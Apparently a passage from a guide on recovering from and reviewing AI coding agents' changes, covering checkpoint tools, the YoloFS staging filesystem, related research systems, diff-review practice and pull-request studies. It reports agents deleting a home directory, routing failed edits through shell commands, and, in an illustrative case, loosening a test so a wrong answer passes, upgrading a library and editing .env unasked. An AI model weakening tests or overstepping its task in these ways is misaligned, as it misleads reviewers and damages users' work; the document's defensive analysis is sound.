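Restoring a checkpoint changes the branch, the index and the files to return them to their earlier state. According to Conductor's *Checkpoints*, restoring also permanently deletes the selected message and everything after it in the chat. Any code changes the user has made since that message are lost along with the agent's.

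### Shell commands and ignored files

A tool that only logs edits doesn't record changes made by shell commands. In Conductor's example, an agent installs a package, generates a database migration, edits `main.ts` and adds its changes to the index. If the user then restores an earlier checkpoint in such a tool, `main.ts` goes back to its old contents, but the lockfile changes and the migration remain, and the index still holds the agent's version of `main.ts`. The next commit could include the change the user thought they had undone.

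Conductor, which competes with Claude Code and Cursor, names both as examples. But Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude Code's checkpoints don't track files that only shell commands have changed. They also leave out edits by most subagents. But if the editing tool has already changed a file in the main conversation, a rewind also reverses changes to that file from `sed -i`, a shell command that edits files in place.

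Agents sometimes use the shell to make ordinary edits. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) examined 136 runs of an agent called Pi that had changed an existing Python file without setting off the study's edit trigger. In 90 of them, the editing tool returned an error, and the agent then ran a shell command that appeared to write to the same file. In one run, three edits to a file failed with the same error before the agent ran `sed -i` on it twice. Only seven of the 90 runs had the clearest evidence, which was that the file's text differed when read just before and just after the command. The 136 runs weren't a random sample, so the study can't show how often agents do this. It does show that a tool that logs only its own edits can miss a change that the user would call an edit.

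A shadow repository catches most of these changes but usually skips ignored files. The *Checkpoints* documentation for Kilo Code, another coding agent, gives `.env` and the folder of installed libraries as examples. If the agent overwrites `.env`, a restore won't bring back any password it held. If the agent upgrades a library, a restore returns `package.json` to the old version number but leaves the new library installed, so the user has to reinstall the old version.

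Some tools leave out more than Git would. Roo Code excludes images, archives, database files and logs from its snapshots. Docker's agent skips newly added files larger than 2 MiB. Cline says its checkpoints capture "everything, including files not tracked by Git". That covers the untracked `notes.md` but may not cover the ignored `.env`.

An edit log can do better with ignored files. Anthropic lists no exception for them in the SDK, so if the agent changes `.env` through the editing tool, the log should have a copy. Each design saves some changes that the other misses, which is a good reason to have both, as OpenDev does. Neither could restore `.env` if a shell command deleted it before the agent had ever edited it.

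### Restores that undo too much

A tool may take more snapshots than it lets the user return to. Kilo Code takes one before and one after each call to the model, and a single request can involve many calls, but the user can only go back to just before one of their own messages. Suppose the user asks the agent to rename a function throughout a project, and it gets 19 steps right but breaks the tests in the twentieth. Kilo Code's "Revert to here" button undoes all 20. Shorter requests give the user more points to return to, and so do commits after each piece of work that passes its tests. Cline saves a checkpoint after every tool use, so the user can undo less at a time, but Cline warns that frequent snapshots can slow the tool and take up a lot of storage in very large repositories.

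Checkpoints of the whole folder also don't record which agent made each change. If agents A and B work in the same workspace and the user reverts A's last turn, B's changes since that point are lost too. Conductor acknowledges this and says its app makes it easy to create separate workspaces. With an edit log, the revert affects only files that A edited, but B's edits to those files can still be lost.

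A user's edits can be lost in the same way as agent B's. Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, from the documentation of Amazon's coding agent, warns that if the user edits a file after Kiro has saved a snapshot of it, restoring that snapshot discards the edit. Changes made by a code formatter are lost in the same way. It is safest to commit or copy manual edits before restoring. Kilo Code reduces the risk by taking a snapshot of the current files before it reverts, so the user can undo the revert until they send a new message.

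### Outside the project

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore an agent's state and found that checkpoints of project files generally exclude installed system software, running services and files outside the chosen folder. Kiro states that its command-line tool doesn't track files outside the working directory. In tools with these limits, restoring a checkpoint won't undo an agent's changes to the user's shell settings or reinstall a compiler that the agent removed.

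Where a tool stores its checkpoints also affects which deletions they survive. OpenDev and Kilo Code keep theirs in hidden folders inside the user's home directory, so a command like the `rm -rf "$HOME"` behind the GPT-5.6 deletions would destroy both the project and its checkpoints. Conductor keeps its references in the project's `.git` folder, so deleting that folder removes them along with the rest of the history. A shadow repository elsewhere on the disk would survive that deletion.

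A shadow repository has no copy of the user's `.git`, so restoring files doesn't undo commits. If the agent committed its work before the restore, the commit stays on the branch and `git status` shows the restored files as uncommitted changes. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a research system with more thorough snapshots, reports the same limit for a repository at the top of the workspace and notes that network requests can't be undone.

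Some hosted products save more than local tools do. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says its checkpoints include connected databases as well as files and the conversation. Replit can do this because it runs the whole development environment. A tool on the user's own machine rarely has that control over a database, and even Replit can't take back an email the program has sent.

### Why a checkpoint doesn't replace a commit

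Many checkpoints expire, often without the user doing anything:

| Tool | When it takes a checkpoint | Limit on what it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each user prompt | The 100 most recent in a session, deleted about 30 days after the last one |
| Kiro command line | During the session | Deleted when the session ends |
| Kilo Code | Before and after each model call | Older than 7 days may be deleted |
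| Hermes | Before edits and recognised destructive commands | 20 per project and 500 MB in total |
| Cline | After each tool use | No default limit |

Kilo Code's limit is the most awkward because a checkpoint can be deleted while an open session still lists it. Kilo stores each snapshot's identifier in the conversation, where Git can't find it, so Git treats the snapshot as unneeded. Conductor's private references avoid this problem. Cline's checkpoints last longer, but "Delete All History" removes them along with the user's tasks, according to an older Cline page, *Checkpoints and Messages*.

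Most of these checkpoints also exist only on one machine. An ordinary `git push` doesn't upload them, so a colleague can't inspect them, and they are lost if the disk fails.

*Checkpoints Are Recovery, Not History* (Bob, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an autonomous agent, adds that a snapshot doesn't record why anything changed, whereas a commit can carry a message, pass automated checks and go through review in a pull request. That advantage depends on somebody writing a useful message and reading the change. An unreviewed commit called "fix" explains less than a checkpoint next to the prompt that produced it. *Tracybot* (2026) tries to combine checkpoints and commits. It takes hidden snapshots of an agent's edits and, when the developer commits, links them to the new commit with a Git note, a comment attached to a commit without altering it.

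### The case for relying on checkpoints

Automatic checkpoints work even when people forget to commit. A snapshot of the whole working tree could have saved some of the uncommitted work that users reported losing. Bui presents OpenDev's undo as a way to reverse uncommitted changes "without requiring the user to know git". Someone building a first website with an agent may never learn what Git's index is, and for them a "Restore" button is far better than nothing. Bob accepts that easy recovery from a bad step is a real benefit.

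Cline says that with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero", and suggests automatically approving the agent's actions and then reviewing the final result. This is reasonable for edits to project files that the snapshots cover, but poor advice for shell commands run with the user's full permissions, which can cause harm that no checkpoint in the project can reverse. Cline gives no figures for how often a restore recovers everything.

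Checkpoints also aren't always available to people who don't use Git. Kilo Code skips them automatically if Git isn't installed or the folder isn't a repository. A beginner could work for weeks without any and find out only when they try to revert and read in a banner that the files haven't changed back.

Users can test what their own tool's checkpoints save in a few minutes. In a scratch project, they can create one untracked file and one ignored file, ask the agent to overwrite both with a shell command, and then restore the checkpoint to see whether each file's original contents return.

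## Can every file change be held for review before it takes effect?

A filesystem can hold back every file change an agent makes, because programs have to go through it to read or write a file. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to do this. It covers shell commands as well as edits, inside and outside the project. It can't hold back an email or a change to a remote database, and the user can still miss a harmful change and accept it.

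YoloFS is a research prototype for Linux, named after "YOLO mode", which means running an agent with its approval prompts switched off. The agent runs most commands without asking, and the user reviews the results at the end.

### Why Git, snapshots and overlays fall short

According to Zhong and colleagues, a system that lets an agent write anywhere on a disk should provide an undo command, show what each command changed, and block accesses that can't be undone. They argue that no existing tool does all three.

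Git covers only the files it tracks in one repository, and the agent can delete Git's records. Extending Git to the whole disk would be slow, because it finds changes by scanning folders and then stores copies of the changed files. It also scans only when someone runs it, by which time the old contents may be gone, and no setting fixes this.

Snapshot filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can quickly save the state of a large area of disk because successive versions share their unchanged data. Their most basic limit is that changes still take effect at once, so the user can only reverse them afterwards. There are two lesser problems. A snapshot combines the changes from every program, so returning to it can also discard a document the user saved in the meantime, and users have to move their existing files onto a disk with the right format. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids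 both of these by giving the agent a container with its own ZFS storage.

OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, holds changes back by putting a writable layer over the original files. Everything the agent changes goes into that layer. However, renaming a 10 GB file copies all 10 GB into the layer. A single layer also contains only the combined result of all the commands, so undoing one command requires a new layer for each, which slows down file lookups. In the researchers' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots, while an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session. One layer may be enough for a user who only wants to accept or reject a whole session.

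*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents BranchFS, which also gives an agent a separate workspace. Unlike YoloFS, which runs inside the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), BranchFS needs no administrator rights. But when Zhong and colleagues tested BranchFS, operations such as renaming and listing files took more than 20 times as long as on the other filesystems, and a bug stopped it partway through a larger test.

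### How YoloFS holds a change

YoloFS sits between the agent and the ordinary filesystem. The command `yolo run` starts a program with YoloFS as the root of every folder it can see, which leaves the program no route to the real files. YoloFS then keeps three things:

- a store with the contents of the files that the agent has created or changed;
- a map that links each affected path to a file in the store, to a location on the real disk, or to nothing;
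- a journal that lists the changes to the map in order.

When the agent opens a real file to edit it, YoloFS copies the file into the store and points the map at the copy. Later edits go to the copy. When the agent reads a file, YoloFS checks the map and uses the real file only if it finds no entry. The agent therefore sees its own changes, while programs outside YoloFS still see the originals.

Deletions and renames change only the map. If an agent had the user's permission to modify the home directory and ran `rm -rf "$HOME"`, the files would disappear from the agent's view but stay on the disk.

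At the end, `yolo review` lists the files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can then run `yolo commit` (unrelated to a Git commit) to write the changes to the real disk, run `yolo abort` to discard them, or leave them for later. YoloFS refuses both commands if they come from a program on the agent's side.

### Six operations on one folder

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent performs six operations:

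| Step | Operation | Change to the map | Files the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empties `a/x` | `a/x` points to stored file 1, which is empty | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 2 | Writes new text to `a/x` | None, because the text goes into stored file 1 | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 3 | Deletes `a/y` | `a/y` points to nothing | `a/x` (new text), `a/z` |
| 4 | Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` points to stored file 1, and `a/x` to nothing | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` |
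| 5 | Creates a folder `c` | `c` points to a new, empty folder in the store | `a/y` (new text), `a/z`, empty `c` |
| 6 | Renames `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` points to the real folder `a`, and `a` to nothing | `c/b/y` (new text), `c/b/z` |

The real disk still has `a/x`, `a/y` and `a/z` with their original contents. The map entries for `x` and `y` moved with the folder in step 6, so the agent finds the new text at `c/b/y`. YoloFS never copied `z`, so the file's size didn't matter.

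The review shows that `a` is now `c/b`, that `x` is gone and that `y` has changed. If the user commits, YoloFS creates `c`, moves the real folder into it, deletes `x` and replaces `y` with stored file 1. If the user aborts, it clears the store, the map and the journal.

### Going back one command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. It then gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If a later command edits a file stored before the marker, YoloFS copies the file first, so the earlier version survives. To go back, it rebuilds the old map from the journal and replaces the current one. Ordinary reads and writes use only the current map, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

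Returning to an earlier snapshot doesn't erase the changes made after it. For example, an agent might run a code generator, see that it has replaced a file, and return to the snapshot taken before the run. If the agent then finds that the project needs the new file, it can return to the state it abandoned. The user can also inspect abandoned changes, which helps when a command did something malicious, whereas a ZFS rollback discards them.

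### Permission by path

Rollback cannot undo an agent's reading of a secret, so YoloFS can block reads. The user gives a file or folder one of five settings: allow everything, ask about everything, ask only about writes, allow reading but not writing, or deny everything. A folder's setting applies to its contents unless a file or folder inside it has its own.

When a program tries to access a path that requires permission, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can turn an answer into a lasting rule, but the agent can't change the rules or approve its own requests.

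YoloFS asks by default before a program enters the home directory. If the malicious Rust library described earlier made a build try to open the login key `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, the user would see the attempt and could refuse it. The agent would then see the refusal alongside the staged changes, and could go back and choose another library.

Rules about paths can also stay useful longer than rules about commands. In one test by Zhong and colleagues, Codex wrapped a simple `sed -i` edit in several lines of checks. A "don't ask again" rule for `sed -i` would allow in-place edits to any file, while a rule for the exact command would probably never apply again. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* suggests setting a rule on a parent folder so that the next hundred accesses inside it need no prompt.

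Because a path rule applies to every program the agent runs, allowing access to `~/.ssh` so that the agent can push to GitHub also lets a malicious build script read the keys there. By default, YoloFS doesn't prompt for access to files inside the project, so users have to add a rule to protect a password in `.env`.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents can use this information, Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In some projects, the harmful code was visible in a short script. In others, it was behind a Makefile and further scripts, or in a compiled program without source code.

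Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects when it worked alone. In the other project, it decompiled the program and asked the user before going further. Copilot also let the damage happen in 10 projects. Gemini did so in nine and couldn't run the command in the other two.

In every project, Codex's sandbox blocked the command, so Codex asked the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The researchers left these outcomes unresolved. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it could do, so a user might well have approved it.

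With YoloFS, Claude Code received a list of changed files after each command, but no instruction to look for damage. It noticed the harm and went back in 8 of the 11 projects. In one, it saw that a tool for checking code style had deleted two files, which it described as unusual for such a tool. It accepted the changes in the other three:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment.
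- An installation script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with default settings for production. The agent judged the new contents "safe and expected".
- A tool for repairing settings reset two configuration files. The agent took the changes for legitimate fixes.

The commands in these three cases ranged from a readable script to a compiled program, so the difficulty of seeing a command's effects doesn't explain why the agent missed the damage. It missed damage that looked like part of the job. A better summary of the changes might not help, because the agent had already seen what changed and misjudged it.

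YoloFS kept the real files safe in all 11 projects, and in these three the user could still have rejected the changes. That protection depends on the reviewer spotting the damage. Most people would probably notice a missing source folder, but a changed `.env` file looks harmless until somebody opens it. If the user commits that change, the old password is gone from the real disk.

The experiment probably shows YoloFS at its best, because the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code and a few changed files were easy to notice. A separate speed test based on Linux kernel development ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. Nobody can read a list that long carefully, and a reviewer could easily miss a deleted source file among the build output.

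Eleven projects are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample of such accidents, 8 out of 11 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The result doesn't show how often the agent would undo good work by mistake, because the researchers didn't include harmless versions of the same commands. Wu, Chen and colleagues did include them in their test of command approval.

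### Fewer prompts on routine tasks

A second experiment tested whether YoloFS gets in the way of ordinary work. It had 112 tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project. The table gives the average number of times per task that the user had to respond:

| Harness | Tasks completed | User responses per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
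| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the interruptions from Claude Code without reducing its success. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where Claude Code alone needed 0.8 user responses per task and YoloFS needed none. Outside the project, Claude Code alone needed 1.1 and YoloFS needed 0.9. YoloFS can skip the prompts inside the project because the user can still reject those changes later.

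Codex did as well on both measures, though it often had to run a command twice, first in its sandbox and then outside it. Unlike YoloFS, it doesn't hold back its changes inside the project.

These numbers don't show that people made better decisions, because a script answered every prompt and always chose "allow". The count also leaves out the final review, which may take longer than answering the prompts it replaces. Claude Code asked about most shell commands in this test, but its current default, auto mode, makes most of those decisions automatically, so YoloFS might save few prompts by comparison.

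### What stands in the way of using it

Speed isn't the main obstacle. YoloFS read and wrote a large file at within 2% of normal speed. In the Linux kernel test, it matched the ordinary filesystem except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit the files at the end, and OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS.

YoloFS is harder to install. It supports only the Linux kernels that come with Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04, so it doesn't run directly on a Mac or on Windows. Users also have to trust new code inside the kernel, where a bug can crash the machine or damage files unrelated to the agent.

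YoloFS connects to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini through a hook, a script that the harness runs before each tool call. The hook sends the agent's commands through YoloFS. A harness's built-in editing tool normally runs inside the harness, so anyone who installs YoloFS should check that the tool's edits are staged too.

Editing files while the agent works also risks losing the user's changes. If the agent has a staged version of `config.ts` and the user then changes the real file, a commit puts the agent's version at that path. Zhong and colleagues describe no check for newer edits to the real file, and they leave conflicts between sessions to other tools. The earlier advice to stop editing until the agent finishes therefore applies here too.

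### Cordon, Planarian and AgentRewind

*Cordon*, a research system from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), holds back all of a task's file changes, along with any messages the agent wants to send, until it has checked them together. Planarian, another research system, built by Guo and colleagues, lets an agent work freely in a container and can return the container to an earlier state. A third, *AgentRewind*, lets the agent decide to return to an earlier point when it gets stuck.

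| System | What it can restore | What it leaves out | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Files that the agent changes through it | Running programs | Large-file speed within 2% of normal |
| Cordon | Files in the workspace, including their permissions | `.git` and installed JavaScript libraries, which its snapshots skip | Median rollback of 4.17 milliseconds |
| Planarian | Files and running programs in the container, and supported database changes | Remote services it has no undo method for | 1% added to task time |
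| AgentRewind | Files in the workspace and the agent's conversation | `.env`, empty folders and most file permissions | Success up from 62.2% to 87.8% with GPT-5.4 |

Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with Git on five scripted mistakes, repeating each three times. After `git reset --hard`, a median of 73 differences remained, and the work could not continue properly in any of the 15 trials. Adding `git clean` fixed 12 of them, while Cordon passed all 15. In the three remaining Git failures, a command had changed a file's mode, the setting that controls who may read, write or run it. Git records only whether a file is executable, so if an agent makes a private file readable by everyone, a reset does not undo that.

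The 4.17 milliseconds is a less useful result, because the Git commands took between 11 and 22 milliseconds and nobody would notice the difference. Cordon also does much of its work in advance by copying the working tree before each command, which takes longer in a large project. To save time, its snapshots skip `.git`, so the perfect score doesn't show that Cordon can recover a damaged Git history.

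Cordon can also check held changes automatically. In one test, a cleanup command tried to delete many files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox would have permitted this, but Cordon cancelled the deletions because their number exceeded a limit. A rule like this could catch some of the damage that a tired reviewer misses, though it wouldn't catch an overwrite of just one file, such as `.env`.

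Planarian restores running programs as well as files. If an agent breaks a web server's settings and restarts the server, putting the old settings file back doesn't change the running server, so Planarian saves the server's memory too. On nine system administration tasks with a snapshot after every tool call, it added 1% to the total time, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 16 software build tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%.

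Planarian adds little overhead, partly because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot and partly because it does so while the agent waits for the model's next response. Guo and colleagues measured this overhead by replaying recorded sessions, which can't show whether an agent would choose the right moment to go back. They did test that choice in video games, and an agent that could go back scored 15 times as high in Mario, but this is little evidence of how well agents would make that choice when repairing code.

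*AgentRewind* tests whether going back to an earlier state helps an agent finish software tasks. Its benchmark, MettleBench, has 82 long engineering tasks, each with an ordered list of hidden requirements. When an agent submits its work, the benchmark describes the first requirement the work fails. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
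|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen point | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Returning to a chosen point can work better than continuing or starting again, as one task shows. The agent had to repair a software library and then produce a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote those files. When the agent continued from there, it made new broken files that didn't match the originals. Starting again restored the originals but threw away the repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake, kept the repairs and completed the task.

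The files and the conversation have to be restored together. When the researchers restored only the conversation, the agent's success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for an agent that carried on without restoring either. The restored conversation no longer matched the files. Tools that can rewind the conversation without the files could cause the same problem.

Some of the improvement may depend on the test. The researchers built MettleBench themselves, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The gain on MettleBench was also small for shorter tasks. The runs had no limit on time or tokens, the units of text that users pay for, so the results don't show whether the extra successes were worth the time and tokens used. In both tests, an automatic checker told the agent that its work had failed. An agent on a real project has only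 the project's own tests, and if they pass after it has damaged something, it may see no reason to go back.

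## What does reviewing the diff catch?

A diff shows every changed line in a project's tracked files, so a person who reads it can catch a deleted file, a weakened test or an edit unrelated to the task. It doesn't show how the code behaves when it runs, and it leaves out ignored files. Studies of pull requests (proposals to merge one branch into another, with the diff open for comment) have found that many agent changes enter a project with no recorded review.

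### A useful reading order

Git lists files in a diff alphabetically, so hundreds of lines of new logic can appear before a one-line change to a test. It makes more sense to start with changes that are quick to check and those that affect how far the reviewer can trust the rest. This order is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

1. Read the list of files. `git diff --name-status` prints one line per file, with `M` for modified, `A` for added, `D` for deleted and `R` for renamed. Any file that the task doesn't explain needs a reason. Git recognises a rename by how similar the two files are, so if the agent moves a file and rewrites most of it, the list shows a deletion and a new file, and the user has to compare them by hand.
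2. Read the tests and configuration, because they determine what a passing test run means. Warning signs include skipped tests, new expected values, wider tolerances and settings that exclude files from the run.
3. Read the dependencies. A new version number for a library can bring in thousands of lines of code that the diff doesn't contain. The lockfile also shows changes to the libraries that the project's own libraries use. GitHub collapses some generated files, including npm's lockfile, so the reviewer has to open them.
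4. Read the logic. By this point the reader knows which tests still check it.

### Which two versions to compare

Suppose the agent's branch, `agent/fix-rounding`, branched from `main` at commit `4f2a9c1`, and a colleague has since added `discount.ts` to `main`. `git diff main agent/fix-rounding` would show that file as deleted, even though the agent didn't delete it. The three-dot form, `git diff main...agent/fix-rounding`, leaves the file out. GitHub uses this form in pull requests.

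The three-dot comparison doesn't show whether the agent's work works with the current `main`, so the user still has to test the merged result. It also hides any commit that the agent made on the local `main` by mistake before starting its branch, because both branches contain that commit.

Running `git diff 4f2a9c1 agent/fix-rounding` compares the branch with the recorded starting commit and would reveal the mistaken commit. But if the agent has merged a newer `main` into its branch, this command shows the colleague's changes as if they were the agent's.

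### A rounding fix with extra changes

Suppose a shop charges 5% tax and rounds it once per invoice. Three 50-cent items should cost $1.58, which is $1.50 plus 7.5 cents of tax rounded up to 8. The program instead rounds the tax on each item from 2.5 cents to 3 and charges $1.59. A test that expects exactly $1.58 fails, and the user asks an agent to fix the rounding error. Afterwards, the list of files reads:

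```
M  package-lock.json
M  package.json
M  src/invoice.ts
D  src/round-line.ts
M  test/invoice.test.ts
```

The change to `invoice.ts` fits the task, and the agent correctly moved the rounding to the end of the calculation. The other four files in the diff need closer review.

The diff alone shows that the test has been weakened. Its `toBe(1.58)` check has become `toBeCloseTo(1.58, 1)`, which accepts any amount within 5 cents. The old wrong answer, $1.59, would now pass, so the test can no longer detect the error the agent fixed. The user can restore the original test from the starting commit and run it against the new code.

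In `package.json`, the agent has upgraded the shop's currency library from version 2 to version 3. The diff shows the new version number, but not that version 3 rounds half cents to the nearest even cent. 7.5 cents still rounds to 8, so even the strict test passes. But 2.5 cents now rounds to 2, so a customer who buys one item pays 52 cents instead of 53. The user would discover this by running the program on a one-item invoice, or perhaps by reading the library's release notes.

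The deleted file, `round-line.ts`, held a helper function that `invoice.ts` no longer needs. A monthly refund script still loads the file. The script doesn't appear in the diff because the agent didn't change it, and the tests pass because none of them runs it. Running the script or searching every tracked file on the branch with `git grep round-line agent/fix-rounding` would reveal the problem.

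Reviewers sometimes look beyond the changed lines. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. In one case, an agent had documented a function, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a more commonly used function from a file the agent hadn't touched.

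While debugging, the agent also set `SEND_RECEIPTS=false` in `.env`. Git ignores that file, so the change doesn't appear in the diff, and no test checks receipts. If the agent worked in the user's own folder, the user's copy of the program stops sending receipts for no apparent reason. Comparing `.env` with the copy saved before the session would reveal the change.

### Running the tests before finishing the review

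Running the branch's tests executes code that nobody has reviewed yet. `npm test` runs whatever command `package.json` specifies, the tests can start other programs, and installing a new library can run a script that comes with it. Outside a sandbox, all of this code runs with the reviewer's permissions.

Rerunning tests adds little risk if the agent has already run them on the same machine with the same permissions. The risk is greater when a reviewer downloads a cloud agent's branch to a laptop that holds login keys, because the agent ran the code in a container and the reviewer may not. Reading the tests, configuration and dependencies first reduces the risk, and running the tests in a container reduces it further.

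### Reviewing each change or waiting until the end

If the agent commits the rounding fix, the looser test, the library upgrade and the deletion separately, the user can read each commit as it arrives or the combined diff at the end.

Small diffs are easier to read attentively, and maintainers sometimes ask for them. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, quote a maintainer who objected to an agent's pull request with "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". They also found that unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, though this may be because large changes involve harder tasks. However, frequent reviews interrupt the user, who may start to skim the diffs as people do with approval prompts.

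The combined diff shows the loosened test next to the fix, where the loosening looks unnecessary because the new code returns exactly $1.58. A reviewer who read only the commit that loosens the test might see it as a reasonable allowance for inexact arithmetic. The combined diff also leaves out changes that the agent later reversed, such as temporary logging.

The combined diff omits changes that a later commit undoes, so it can miss a leaked secret. If the agent commits a password and deletes it in the next commit, the diff doesn't show the password, but pushing the branch still publishes it. `git log -p 4f2a9c1..agent/fix-rounding` shows the changes in each non-merge commit, including the one that added the password.

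Undoing part of the work is easiest when that part has its own commit and nothing depends on it yet. In that case `git revert` can remove the library upgrade and leave the rounding fix in place. If one commit contains everything, the user has to restore `package.json` and the lockfile from the starting commit. If the agent has since used a feature that only version 3 has, the user has to rewrite that code too.

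A reasonable compromise is for the agent to commit each kind of change separately, and for the reviewer to check the file list and tests after each piece of work and read the combined diff before merging. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, also recommend giving agents smaller tasks. They base this on a correlation between more reviewer comments on agents' pull requests and a lower chance of merging, not on a comparison of reviewing in stages with reviewing everything at the end.

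### What happened to 33,596 pull requests

The pull request studies discussed here record what developers did on GitHub. They didn't test reviewers on diffs with known faults, so they can't show how well reviewers catch an agent's mistakes.

Ehsani and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents, in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Projects merged 71.48% of them, but the rate varied widely between agents:

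| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.59% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.22% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.04% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.76% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.04% |

Codex accounts for nearly two-thirds of the pull requests, and without it the overall merge rate would be about 51%. Its lead in merge rate doesn't prove that it writes better code, because the agents worked on different projects and tasks, and Codex users can discard bad work before it becomes a pull request.

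The same researchers examined 600 of the unmerged pull requests. In 38%, no person had engaged meaningfully with the work. Another 23% duplicated existing work, and 17% failed automatic checks. Only 3% were classified as incorrect code and 2% as incomplete code. The researchers assigned each pull request one main reason, so some that failed the checks may also have had faulty logic. Even so, the recorded reasons seldom involve a reviewer finding a mistake by reading the code.

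Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* Of the 353 rejected, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% had another cause, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Of the 364 merged, 79.1% showed neither a round of feedback and revision nor a commit by a reviewer. Reviewers had asked for changes or made them in 15.4%, and the rest were unclear.

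A merge without feedback could mean a reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or that nobody read it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of the 33,596 pull requests it studied. Only 15.9% showed any participation by a person, which could be as little as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The researchers warn that maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment.

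Agents' pull requests can get human attention about as often as people's do. In projects that had both, Duma and colleagues found human participation in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But people participated differently, because about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check.

Yoshioka and colleagues found that the same person submitted and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests and 57.63% of merged human ones. Many agents submit work under a developer's account, so the developer who assigned the task may have carefully reviewed some of these changes before merging them. These merges still lack a second person's approval, which a protected branch can require.

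A merge means that someone accepted the change, but it is weak evidence that the code is sound. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged many agent-written security patches that contained weaknesses, including ways for attackers to inject commands or reach files outside the intended folder. Reviewers often missed these weaknesses while rejecting other patches over minor issues.

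### Whether merged agent code needs more repair

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for faults that came to light after a merge. They searched the 30 days after each merge for a pull request that edited one of the same files and repaired the earlier change, using a language model to identify the repairs. In a sample they checked by hand, 90% of the repairs identified by the model were genuine.

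Over the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. In both groups, half of the affected merges had their first fix within a week.

A high commit count seems to be a warning sign. Within a project, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. The extra commits probably reflect trouble with the task, so the correlation isn't a reason to make agents commit less often. A reviewer who sees 20 commits for a simple fix should probably read the diff more carefully.

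On other measures, agents did about as well as people or better. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the human rate. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people and found that the agents' work was about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely.

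These results can all be true, because a team might fix small faults with a new change and revert only serious ones. Codex, for example, had a low revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of follow-up fixes, 5.5%, among the five agents in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. All three studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests, so they aren't fully independent. Two of them use only pull requests from July 2025 or earlier, so they describe much older models than today's.

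### A company that doubled its pull requests

A more recent study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

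| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
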